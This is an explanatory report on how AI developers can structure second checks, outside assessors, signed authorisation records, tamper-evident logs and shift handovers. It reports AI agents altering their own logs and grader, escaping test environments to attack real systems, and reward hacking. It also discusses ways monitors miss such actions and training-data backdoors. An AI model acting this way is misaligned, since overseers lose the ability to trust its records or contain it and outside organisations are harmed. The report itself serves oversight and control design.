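Clapham shows the harm that followed from one missing check, but not how often second checks work when people carry them out. Researchers have studied this in hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say that two checks lead to fewer errors than one. Only three of the studies were of good quality, and one of those found a clear benefit. A systematic review in 2012 had also found the evidence insufficient.

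These results suggest that a rule requiring two signatures may not produce two checks. A nurse who says "that's five milligrams, isn't it?" has told her colleague what answer to expect. Few of the studies recorded whether the second nurse had worked out the dose for herself. The results don't show that double-checking fails, because most of the studies could not have established whether it works.

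Each checker may also relax because the other is there. Suppose this raises each person's miss rate from 20 to 35 per cent, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Both then miss 0.35² + 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.65, or about 24 per cent of faults, which is more than the 20 per cent that one careful person would miss alone. To guard against this, both checkers should write down their findings before they compare them. Planting an occasional fault also helps, because people look harder when they know there may be something to find.

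The evidence from software is less favourable to formal approval. DORA, a research programme now run by Google, surveys people who build and operate software. It found that teams needing approval from an outside manager or a change board delivered more slowly, and that their changes failed no less often. Its researchers recommend review by a colleague during development, backed by automated tests. A different person still approves the change, but that person can read the code.

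The survey cannot prove that the boards were useless, because companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up boards, and their failure rates might have been higher without them. DORA also counts ordinary failures, such as an update that a team has to reverse, and these are poor evidence about an agent that breaks into another company. Even so, the finding is a fair warning about committees that see only a form, since a board that reads a one-page summary of each change is very unlikely to notice a stray network route.

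DORA's 2024 survey found that greater use of AI went with slower and less stable software delivery. In the 2025 survey, greater use went with faster delivery, but stability was still worse. A plausible explanation is that AI helps teams write changes faster than they can check them, although the surveys cannot establish the cause.

A sensible design for an AI developer would put the second person close to the work but outside the team's chain of command. She would need her own access to the live system and enough protected time to use it. A company of six may be unable to arrange this for every change. It could still have a second person check the few changes that affect the boundary or the safeguards, and hire someone from outside if all its staff have worked on the model.

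### When AI writes the change and reviews it

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, though people may still have decided what to build. A rule that authors cannot approve their own work assumes that the author is a person and that colleagues can keep up. If agents write most of the changes, reviewers may have far more to read than before, and an obvious response is to have another agent read it.

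An AI reviewer can examine every line of a long change at any hour, and it has no financial stake in the launch. It does not get bored after reviewing many changes in a day, when a person might start to skim. A team that adds an AI reviewer to its human one will probably catch more ordinary programming mistakes.

Problems arise when the same model is both builder and reviewer. Pang and colleagues warn that a reviewer given the builder's premises and context may only restate the builder's conclusion. Telling one copy of a model that it is a strict security auditor changes its tone and perhaps what it attends to, but does not give it new information or change its training.

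Using a model from another developer should help, though perhaps less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of several hundred models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The questions were exam-style, so the figure may not apply to code review, but it is a reason not to assume that two good models will make different mistakes.

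Besides honest mistakes, a reviewer may face deliberate deception. The OpenAI agents that tampered with their logs in July 2026 also altered the program that graded them, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who cite the United Nations panel's brief. They compare this with the rule in finance that traders do not settle their own trades. A model that would tamper with a grader might also try to mislead a reviewer, and would find this easier if the reviewer were a copy of itself. Like a monitor, the reviewing agent should run where the author cannot interfere with it, and it should read the system's own records instead of the author's summary.

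MewDesign uses a form of independent checking that doesn't require a second person or model. When one of its agents asks a server to install a new version, the reply confirms only that the server received the request. The workflow therefore checks which version is running, using a source separate from the request. The model that requested the change may be wrong about whether it worked, but its mistake doesn't affect the result of this check.

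Under the definition used here, an AI reviewer cannot count as the second holder of an authorisation, because a holder is a named person who answers for the decision. A model has no job to lose, and a court cannot question it about why it signed. If it gave a bad approval, the developer could retrain it, but whoever had decided to rely on it would still be responsible.

An AI reviewer could still block changes. If it wrongly rejects a sound change, a person can review the change and overrule it, though this takes some time, whereas nobody may look again at a dangerous change it wrongly approves until something goes wrong. A developer could therefore let an AI's objection stop any change automatically, but still require a person's signature on the three authorisations.

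A person who authorises changes may sign whatever the AI recommends. Someone who has to approve 200 changes in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and will soon be reading only summaries. The record would then show a person's approval without any human judgement behind it. The only real solution is to ask people for fewer approvals. MewDesign reserves three for them: the plan, the exact version that goes to the test servers, and the release to customers. An AI developer should also require a person's approval for any change to the boundary, the graders or the monitors, and for any new tool or permission for the model. Agents could review most of the remaining changes without a person signing each one.

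### Outside holders with the power to stop work

Even if a company separates its staff carefully, they still have the same employer, hear about the same launch date and, if they own shares, gain from the same success. In *Who Can Say No?* Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that somebody outside the company therefore needs the power to stop dangerous work. They define control as identifiable people being able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time to make a difference, and being accountable if they fail to. They say the companies that build the systems currently also make the decisions, and outside evaluators can only look and warn.

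One proposal would place a supervisor inside each leading AI company, with an employee's access and the authority to halt actions on a published list. The list would cover starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set capability, and letting agents work outside a sandbox. To keep the supervisors' funding independent, all participating companies would pay into a common fund, so that none paid its own supervisor directly. A concern would go first to a named senior person, then to the board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

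The model for this is banking, where supervisors can ask a question, then issue a warning, then give an order. Rosenbacke and colleagues also give examples of what can happen when the checker is not independent. The regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. The auditor Arthur Andersen took millions from Enron and approved its accounts, and both companies collapsed.

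There are good arguments against such a supervisor. She would depend on the company for information and help in understanding it. She might stop work that was safe, so there would at least need to be a quick way to appeal. A company could sign the contract and then withdraw when a stop threatened to erase a year's lead. If only one company accepted a supervisor, its less careful rivals could gain from every stop, so the paper suggests that her power should take effect only once a set number of companies have signed.

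Formal powers may also go unused. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad authority over it, but never took the strongest step available before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends, so they have an interest in the argument's success, though that does not make it wrong.

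OpenAI chose a more modest arrangement. In September 2026 Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi describe what each organisation will do.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Published terms |
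|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within an agreed scope |
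| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks, with a longer study intended for early 2027 |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce is fairly independent financially, because it accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. It is less independent technically. It can run some of its own tests on a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read their raw chains of thought. But OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access, and it must also approve the staff Transluce sends.

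Transluce controls what its report says, subject to two restrictions. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and it may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

The terms that Transluce lists don't let it stop a run or a release, but it can take concerns directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which has the authority to delay a release and will receive the full report without redactions. This puts Transluce in a stronger position than if it advised the executive who wants to launch. However, the committee's published authority concerns releases, and the attack on Hugging Face came from a test. The report also isn't timed to releases, so a model could reach customers before the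 committee has read what Transluce found.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives Apollo a similar right to explain the limits of its work in public. According to thezvi, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but cannot object simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The confirmation requirement is a reasonable protection against rumour, but it gives OpenAI some influence over the kind of evidence that would most embarrass it.

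Critics have focused on those conversations. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. Von Arx values interviews because employees can point out what an outsider has not asked about. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, errors in what employees say do not correlate with errors in the company's official account.

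OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. But the company had recently dismissed three safety researchers, all of whom have criticised the new terms. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. thezvi reports that the stated reason for the dismissals was improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was justified, an employee who knows about the dismissals may hesitate to speak to an assessor.

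Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further and argues that an investigation is not truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what the investigators see. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published terms support much of the article's description. The objection is stronger for some assessors than for others. Transluce's unpaid review of OpenAI's tests is a narrow but real outside check. Goodfire's work is closer to technical help for OpenAI's researchers, which may well make models safer but does not give the public a second opinion.

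The agreements also leave out one of the main jobs of an outside holder, which is to check whether the company follows its own safety procedures. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments examines this at OpenAI. The omission fits the company's earlier view of outside testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. An assessor with that brief can find that a monitor works well in tests without learning that staff have left it switched off.

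The law may fill part of this gap. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), an Illinois law will require companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. Such an auditor could discover that nobody had signed an isolation authorisation, but usually only after the test was over.

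### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on the day the company announced its assessors. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, though it knew they were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the models' escape in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public about how closely it supervised such tests.

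The complaint states that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. It is hard to judge severity from the number without knowing what OpenAI counted as a loss of control. The state says the company has refused to provide detailed information about the full set of incidents.

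OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said the company had worked extensively and openly to understand and correct its models' behaviour, and would keep working with the attorney general's office. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on any of the allegations.

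The claim about internal policies bears most directly on who should hold the authorisations. If it is true, OpenAI had rules that might have prevented some of the harm, and the people running the tests were able to proceed without following them. A separate holder with the power to refuse could have stopped them, provided she checked the environment herself and had no stake in the launch date. If the claim is false and staff followed the rules, the rules were inadequate, and a second signature on the same form might not have helped.

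The state wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, impose civil penalties and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Such an order would let an outsider stop OpenAI's tests, but the judge would rule months or years after the agents had reached Hugging Face.

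## What the records must contain

The record of each authorisation should give the exact version, the scope, the evidence, any open objections, the holder, the time of signing, the expiry, and links to the other records. A judge who rules on a test months later has to rely on what people wrote down at the time, and so does an engineer who needs to know whether last month's approval covers today's model.

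### One change and its records

The following example is invented. The company from the earlier examples now sells checkpoint 1180 as a chatbot that can search the web. It wants the model to answer questions about data by writing and running short programs, so it plans a reinforcement learning run in which the model practises with a code-execution tool. At first, only staff will use the resulting model.

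On 1 June the head of infrastructure security signs isolation record I-31 for environment 12. The head of evaluations signs test record T-31 the next day, and training begins. It pauses for review every 100 steps (updates of the weights). The grader checks only what the model's programs print, and at the second pause a researcher reading transcripts notices that the model has started writing programs that print the expected answer without calculating it.

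Engineers correct the grader, but T-31 covers only the old one, so the training program blocks further training. The head of evaluations signs a replacement, T-32, and training restarts from step 100, before the cheating began. (In February 2026 Anthropic similarly discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking.) Training then runs to step 400. The last checkpoint solves slightly more tasks than the one from step 300 but violates more of its limits, so the company releases the earlier one to staff.

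| Entry | Isolation record I-31 | Test record T-32 | Release record R-31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Environment 12, settings file 9c41…; checkpoint 1180 and anything trained from it in this run | Weights from step 100, hash 7be2…; task set 5, grader 4, tool 1.2, prompt 3 and monitor 8, each with its hash | Weights from step 300, hash d05a…; tool 1.2, prompt 4, cyber filter 14 and monitor 8, each with its hash |
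| Scope | 31 listed paths, all closed except the connection to the model | Train to step 400 with a pause every 100 steps, then evaluate the saved checkpoints | 200 named staff; programs run in a sealed sandbox; no access to training code |
| Evidence | Path list, a second engineer's scan, 500 hours of escape attempts | Safety case, transcripts from T-31, a trial of the new grader on 300 known cheats | Evaluations of the step 300 weights, filter tests, checks on the live staff system |
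| Open objections | "The model that tried to escape had not yet practised with the tool." Answer: repeat the attempts at every pause | "The new grader may miss subtler cheating." Answer: two people read 200 transcripts at every pause | "Staff will paste in customer data." Answer: not solved, so staff who handle customer records are excluded |
| Holder | R. Osei, head of infrastructure security | L. Brandt, head of evaluations | M. Castellano, chief operating officer |
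| Signed | 1 June, 10:40 | 8 June, 09:15 | 22 June, 16:05 |
| Expires | 15 June, or on any edit to a listed path | 14 June, or at step 400 | 31 August, or on any change to a listed file |
| Links | T-31 and T-32 depend on it | Replaces T-31; stops if I-31 lapses | Uses results from T-32; I-32 covers the staff sandbox |

The evidence for R-31 concerns the weights from step 300. A team could easily test the last checkpoint, decide to release an earlier one, and attach the wrong results.

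The objections entry can be the most useful part of the record when something goes wrong, though teams may be tempted to leave it blank. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use too long. If the record shows who dismissed each warning and why, a colleague can later check whether the reasons were sound.

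The record should also explain why the holder chose this version over the alternatives. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and kept the one trained without some early tasks meant to teach the model to respect boundaries. Employees found that version much more usable, and although it did slightly worse on alignment tests, the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic is now fairly confident that removing the tasks was a mistake. A record with both sets of scores and the reason for the choice helps the next team see which assumption failed. *Statement 35*, part of an Australian government standard for AI systems, requires agencies to state in the change record why they are deploying or updating a system.

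Pang and colleagues describe a working version of such records at MewDesign. Each human approval is a receipt that names the approver, action, target, version, scope and time. The workflow marks the receipt as used after the action, so nobody can reuse it. It also requires exact wording, which stops an agent from treating "approved if the tests pass" as permission to go ahead. When someone replied with the approval phrase and some extra text, the work waited another two hours for a reply in the correct form.

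MewDesign's agents post through a person's account, so the account name doesn't show who wrote an entry. A holder should sign each of the three authorisations with something no agent can operate, such as a physical security key.

### Tying an approval to one version

The hashes in these records could come from SHA-256, a common function that turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. There are 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible hashes, so nobody can expect to find a second file with the same hash by trial and error.

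The holder puts the hash in the record and signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only she can use. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that she signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. Before a server loads the model, it computes the hash of its copy of the file and compares the result with the hash in the record. If they differ, the server does not load the file, even if the filename is correct.

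The holder should sign a *manifest*, a list of all the files that make up the system with a hash for each, because a hash of the weights alone would not reveal a change to the data, prompts, tools or safeguards. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes that evidence should specify, among other things, the model, prompts, tools, permissions, data, memory, and the settings of safeguards and monitors. He does not claim that his framework improves decisions.

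Some parts of a system have no file to hash. If a tool calls another company's service, that company can change the service without telling anyone. The record can give only the supplier's version number and the date, so the approval should expire sooner.

In *Arya Forge*, Bhatnagar and Marla (2026) tested approvals tied to a manifest, using financial training data at Arya.ai, where both work. They built 19 test cases. The system accepted three sound releases and blocked 11 faulty ones, including releases with expired approvals, approvals for a different dataset, or altered files. It also rejected four harmless variations, such as a ratio with its unit spelled out as "times".

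In the remaining case, the system accepted a release even though its evidence had changed after the approval, because the system checked the evidence only when it recorded the approval. A developer can avoid this by keeping a protected copy of the evidence or by checking the hashes again at release. Bhatnagar and Marla also note that someone who can replace both the files and the recorded hashes can make a false release look consistent. The people who prepare a release should therefore not be able to edit the records it will be checked against.

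### What signed build records can prove

A *signed build record* describes how a file was made. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that a model's record should identify its data, code, software environment, training settings and hardware, and include a checksum of the training logs. A second set of claims, made at release, would include the results of security scans and the permissions the model needs. A program would check these claims and allow the model in, block it, or quarantine it until someone supplied the missing evidence. The design has a test plan but no published results yet.

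A valid signature proves that someone with the key made these claims about this exact file, but the claims may be false. An intruder who controlled the training program could have it sign a false list of data. Even an accurate record cannot rule out a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a rare trigger. The hashes would all match if the approved data already contained the poisoned examples that taught the model this behaviour.

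*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a working system for verifying the training itself. The system attests to the progress of a training run and detects attacks on the data. Its creators tested it on models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights and consider it practical for academic and openly published models, so its use at the largest developers remains unproven. Attested training can still teach a model bad habits. In the invented run, the model learned to cheat from approved tasks and an approved grader, so a perfect record of T-31 would have shown nothing wrong.

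### Evidence that goes out of date

Rerunning every test after every change uses a lot of resources, so developers reuse old results. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) sets out when this is safe. An authorised person or system must have signed the result under the current rules for that test and for the same intended use. The result must be a pass that has not expired, and the hashes of the test's listed dependencies must be unchanged.

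A program built to enforce these conditions was tested against nine kinds of bad evidence, such as results for an old dataset or a pass that a team had signed for its own model. It stopped eight. A simpler program that mainly checked signatures stopped only three.

The ninth got through because the test depended on something that nobody had listed. To find out how common this is, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 changes to 714 public machine-learning projects. In 3.3 per cent of the changes, the project would have reused a result even though some unlisted code or setting it depended on had changed. Evaluations were the worst affected, with 4.9 per cent of reused results out of date. The researchers examined 40 of the flagged changes by hand and confirmed a missing dependency in 36. In 14 of those, the change had plausibly altered the result. These were public projects, so the rates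 at large AI developers could be higher or lower.

One of the projects was the software that the assessor's office in Cook County, Illinois, uses to value homes. In January 2024 an engineer corrected a line in the evaluation script that capped estimated values at 1 instead of keeping them from falling below 1. The project's list of dependencies left out the script, so the standard command would have reused the old evaluation. The maintainers added the scripts to the list that August, and the researchers found no out-of-date results in the 141 changes that followed.

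When a program added the code that each stage imports, the share of changes with out-of-date results fell from 3.3 to 0.4 per cent, while the share of stages that had to run again rose only from 16.6 to 18.4 per cent.

A developer can also rerun a random sample of the tests whose results it reuses. If it reruns a fraction *ρ* of them, and a missing dependency affects *n* releases, then:

chance that nobody notices = (1 − *ρ*)ⁿ

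If a tenth of the tests are rerun and ten releases are affected, the chance that the reruns miss all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. That is too high to rely on reruns for any particular release. But one surprising rerun result is a good reason to suspect that the dependency lists are incomplete, and to check all of them.

Evidence can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing, because attackers find new ways past a filter. Srivastava would give each piece of evidence a review date and, if needed, a firm expiry date, and would not let an authorisation outlast the evidence it depends on. T-32 follows this rule, ending the day before I-31 does. Once the evidence for a claim expires, the claim counts as unresolved, and nobody may treat it as safe. Srivastava acknowledges that many small changes can add up without any of them triggering a new test, and suggests that each organisation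 set a limit on the total.

The dates should differ by type of evidence. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, expect findings about a model's behaviour to become outdated fastest, because models and attack methods change quickly. Findings about who has authority to decide should last longer. In R-31, the filter tests might need repeating every month, while a yearly check might be enough for the list of people who can sign.

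### A log that the model cannot edit

A model that can edit its own log can delete the record of a failed command or a forbidden connection. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to edit their logs in July 2026. Training may reward such edits if the grader reads the log, so the log has to be kept outside the environment in which the model works.

The best place to record an action is the program that passes the model's requests to its tools. If this program records each request before carrying it out, the model cannot use a tool without leaving an entry. The program then sends a copy to *write-once storage*, which accepts new entries but prevents old ones from being changed or deleted until a set date. In the strictest form of this storage, even an administrator cannot change or delete an entry before that date.

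A *hash chain* makes missing entries visible. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so if somebody removes entry 500, the hash in entry 501 no longer matches the entry before it. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate every later hash to hide the gap. To guard against this, the developer can send the latest hash every few minutes to an outside party, such as an auditor, who keeps it for comparison.

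Write-once storage keeps false entries as well as true ones, along with any passwords or personal data the model came across. A developer can encrypt each run's log with a separate key and destroy that key when the log is no longer needed, which makes the log unreadable without deleting it. No engineer should be able to destroy a key alone.

The log should also keep the model's actions separate from what it wrote about them. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the transcript in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of its actions. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. The reasoning is still worth storing, because it helped the same monitor catch another of the incidents,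 but a reviewer should be able to read the actions without it.

### What stored transcripts revealed at Anthropic

Without its saved transcripts, Anthropic would probably not have known that its models had broken into real systems from a misconfigured test environment. None of the affected organisations had contacted it about the break-ins. Anthropic began searching on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and had identified three incidents by the next day.

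Anthropic had used AI agents for this search because there were too many transcripts to read quickly, and the search missed a group of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August, only because they were collecting transcripts for METR, an outside organisation. The runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which was earlier than the other three and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

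Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

The result is reassuring, but a search that starts from signs of internet access will probably miss harm that leaves no such signs, such as a model altering a file inside the company. The second stage also used a Claude model to judge other Claude models, and the judge may share some of their blind spots.

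An isolation record for every run might have made the first search more reliable. Anthropic had to work out from the transcripts which runs had been able to reach the internet. If each transcript had linked to the record of its environment, staff could have listed every run in the faulty environments directly. The records would have been wrong about the open connection, since nobody knew about it, but they would still have shown which runs shared the same setup.

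The transcripts also let Anthropic correct its account. In July it had reported that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. Researchers later restarted Mythos 5 from points in the stored transcript and made the signs of a real target clearer. The model continued to attack until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what it wrote. To repeat this kind of experiment, a developer has to keep the exact checkpoint as well as the transcript.

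### What the law requires

Several laws now require developers to keep records or show them to others. They apply mainly to companies that build the most capable models.

| Law or code | Date | What the developer must record or report | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | How it trained and tested the model, and the results | The EU's AI Office, on request |
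| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Published July 2025; voluntary | Model documentation, kept for ten years after the model reaches the market; records of serious incidents, kept for at least five years | The AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, and serious incidents, usually within 15 days | The public sees the framework and reports; the state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |
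| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027; registration from November 2026 | A safety framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours | The public sees the framework; the state receives incident reports |
| Illinois's audit law | Audits from January 2028 | An independent audit of compliance | The public sees a summary |

The EU Act also requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to record logs automatically. Companies must keep these logs for at least six months. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

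California lets developers black out trade secrets and security details in the documents they publish, but they must keep the full versions for five years. An investigator can then compare what a company told the public with what it knew.

None of these laws appears to require a signed authorisation for each test, so a developer could comply with all of them without creating anything like I-31. Such records could still matter in court, because SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false statements about how well they follow their own frameworks. If a framework promises that a second person checks every sandbox, signed records are the obvious way to show whether that happened.

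The EU code comes closest to requiring someone to check the records. According to Gomez and colleagues, its eighth commitment makes companies assign responsibility for assessing whether their risk management is adequate, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The paper suggests giving this work to internal auditors, who would report directly to the board and could examine release decisions, overrides, access controls and logs. They would need interviews and technical data as well as policy documents, because a policy shows only what staff were supposed to do. Wider access creates a security risk, which companies could reduce by limiting the length of access or by letting auditors inspect material only in a controlled room.

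### Records completed after the decision

A critic could reasonably say that these records will become a formality. Executives would choose a launch date, the team would do the work, and someone would fill in the forms afterwards to match. AI makes this easier, since a model can write a convincing safety case in a minute.

Software can prevent the crudest version of this. If the training cluster will not start a job without a valid signed record, nobody can start the job first and sign the record later. But people will want a way to bypass the check in emergencies, and an auditor should look first at how often they use it.

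The auditor should sample jobs from the cluster's own list of those that ran, then ask for the record of each. If she starts from the folder of completed records, she will miss any run that has no record. For each job, she can compare the time the approval was signed with the time the job started, and both with the dates of the evidence. An approval signed on Monday cannot have relied on a test that finished on Wednesday. The times should come from a clock that the team cannot adjust.

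Other signs need more judgement. A holder who signed 40 records in ten minutes probably did not read them. Identical answers to different objections suggest that someone copied the text. The auditor can also ask a holder to explain, without notes, what worried her about a particular run and why she accepted it.

An authorisation can be signed on time and still have no influence because executives had already made up their minds. An auditor can't detect this from timestamps, but she can check whether authorisations ever change what happens. Over a year of risky work, she should expect some refusals, smaller tests and delayed starts. If she finds none, the teams may have proposed only sound work, or the people authorising it may never have felt free to refuse. Messages about the launch date can help her tell which, especially if the company promised customers a date before the tests began.

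She does not need to examine every job. If staff completed 5 per cent of the records after the work had started, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

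## Handover between shifts, teams and organisations

A handover transfers responsibility for unfinished work, and AI developers need three kinds. A large training run lasts for weeks, so on-call engineers hand it over between shifts, with each shift doing the same job. When the work moves from training to evaluation, it passes to a team that has a different job and may never have seen the run. When a developer gives a model to an outside tester, responsibility passes to an organisation that has its own managers and computer systems and may use the same words differently.

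Signed records help with all of these, but an engineer who takes over at six in the evening will not read 31 path descriptions and a safety case before the first alert. Someone has to tell her what has changed, what is switched off and what looks odd.

### One moment of transfer

If the engineer going off duty writes "all yours" in a chat channel at 18:00 and leaves, but his replacement is stuck on a train until 18:40, nobody watches the run for forty minutes. Each thinks the other is watching it. If they instead share the job until 19:00, one may pause the run because of an alert, and the other, who has not seen the alert, may restart it.

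Responsibility should move at a single recorded moment, when the receiver accepts it. Until then the outgoing engineer remains in charge, even after sending a handover message, because the message shows only that it was sent. Pilots follow the same rule aloud. The pilot handing over says "you have control" and keeps flying until the other answers "I have control".

Acceptance means little unless the incoming engineer can refuse the handover, for instance because nobody can explain an alert from that afternoon. If she refuses and the outgoing engineer cannot stay, the run should pause. Because a pause is expensive, both teams have a reason to prepare the handover properly.

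Accepting the work does not renew any permission. A test authorisation with five hours left at the shift change still expires five hours later, and the head of evaluations who signed it remains its holder. If she goes on leave, a deputy has to read the evidence and accept that role separately.

### The missing valve on Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. A public inquiry led by Lord Cullen had to rely largely on survivors' memories to work out how the disaster began. The explanation it found most probable starts with two separate jobs on one pump.

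The platform had two pumps, A and B, for condensate, a light liquid fuel. Pump A was out of service that day for an overhaul that had not started. Under a separate permit, contractors had removed a safety valve from the pump's pipework and covered the opening with a metal plate. They could not refit the valve by the end of the day, so their supervisor suspended the permit and left the job for the morning.

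At about a quarter to ten that night, pump B stopped and the crew could not restart it. The night shift knew that the overhaul of pump A had not begun, so they thought they could safely return it to service. They did not know that the valve was missing. When they started pump A, condensate escaped around the plate and exploded at about ten o'clock.

The contractors' permit for the valve recorded the missing part. But the permits for the pump and the valve did not refer to each other, and staff kept suspended permits in a different office from the control room. Nobody mentioned the valve at the shift change either. HSE cites the Cullen Report's conclusion that this failure to pass on information was one of many factors in the disaster. The crew had also set the fire pumps not to start automatically, and neighbouring platforms kept sending oil and gas into the connected pipelines after the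 fire began. A better handover would probably have prevented the first explosion, but it would not have corrected those faults.

The same thing could easily happen with a model. Suppose one ticket records that an evaluation team has paused a test because it ran out of chips, and another records that someone has switched off the cyber filter. The evening engineer finds free chips, sees only the first ticket and restarts the test. Under HSE's permit guidance, staff should link related permits and, if a job cannot finish within one shift, leave it in a safe state with clear instructions for the next. For the paused test, a safe state would mean either switching the filter back on or locking the test so that nobody can restart it without seeing both tickets.

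### What a good shift handover includes

HSE's other example is the Sellafield nuclear site, where in 1983 staff accidentally discharged highly radioactive liquid into the sea after a failure of communication between shifts. HSE recommends that the outgoing and incoming workers meet face to face, speak as well as write, and take joint responsibility for the handover. Both must make sure the message gets across, but their joint responsibility cannot extend to being in charge of the plant afterwards.

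People forget what they hear, but readers can't question a written log or tell from it which entries worried its author. HSE's more general guidance, *Safety critical communications*, suggests using at least two methods for any important message, such as backing up a spoken one in writing.

HSE also says staff should base the handover on an analysis of what the incoming shift needs to know. The outgoing engineer naturally describes what she did, but her replacement mostly needs to know what might go wrong overnight and what he is allowed to do about it. A developer could learn what to include by asking on-call engineers, after each bad night, what they wish someone had told them.

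Some handovers deserve more time than others. The Western Australian Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safety-critical communication* highlights work with complex permits or isolations, people returning after long absences, and handovers between experienced and inexperienced workers. To these, an AI developer could add the first shift after a change to the boundary and any shift with safeguards off.

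Companies seem to neglect handovers even where they know the danger. According to the Energy Institute's *Human factors briefing note no. 10*, HSE studied 16 offshore companies and found that some had not defined responsibilities or information needs, gave too little training or written guidance, and hardly ever checked how handovers were going. Cost is a poor reason to neglect handovers, because three a day, each taking two people 20 minutes, use only two hours of staff time.

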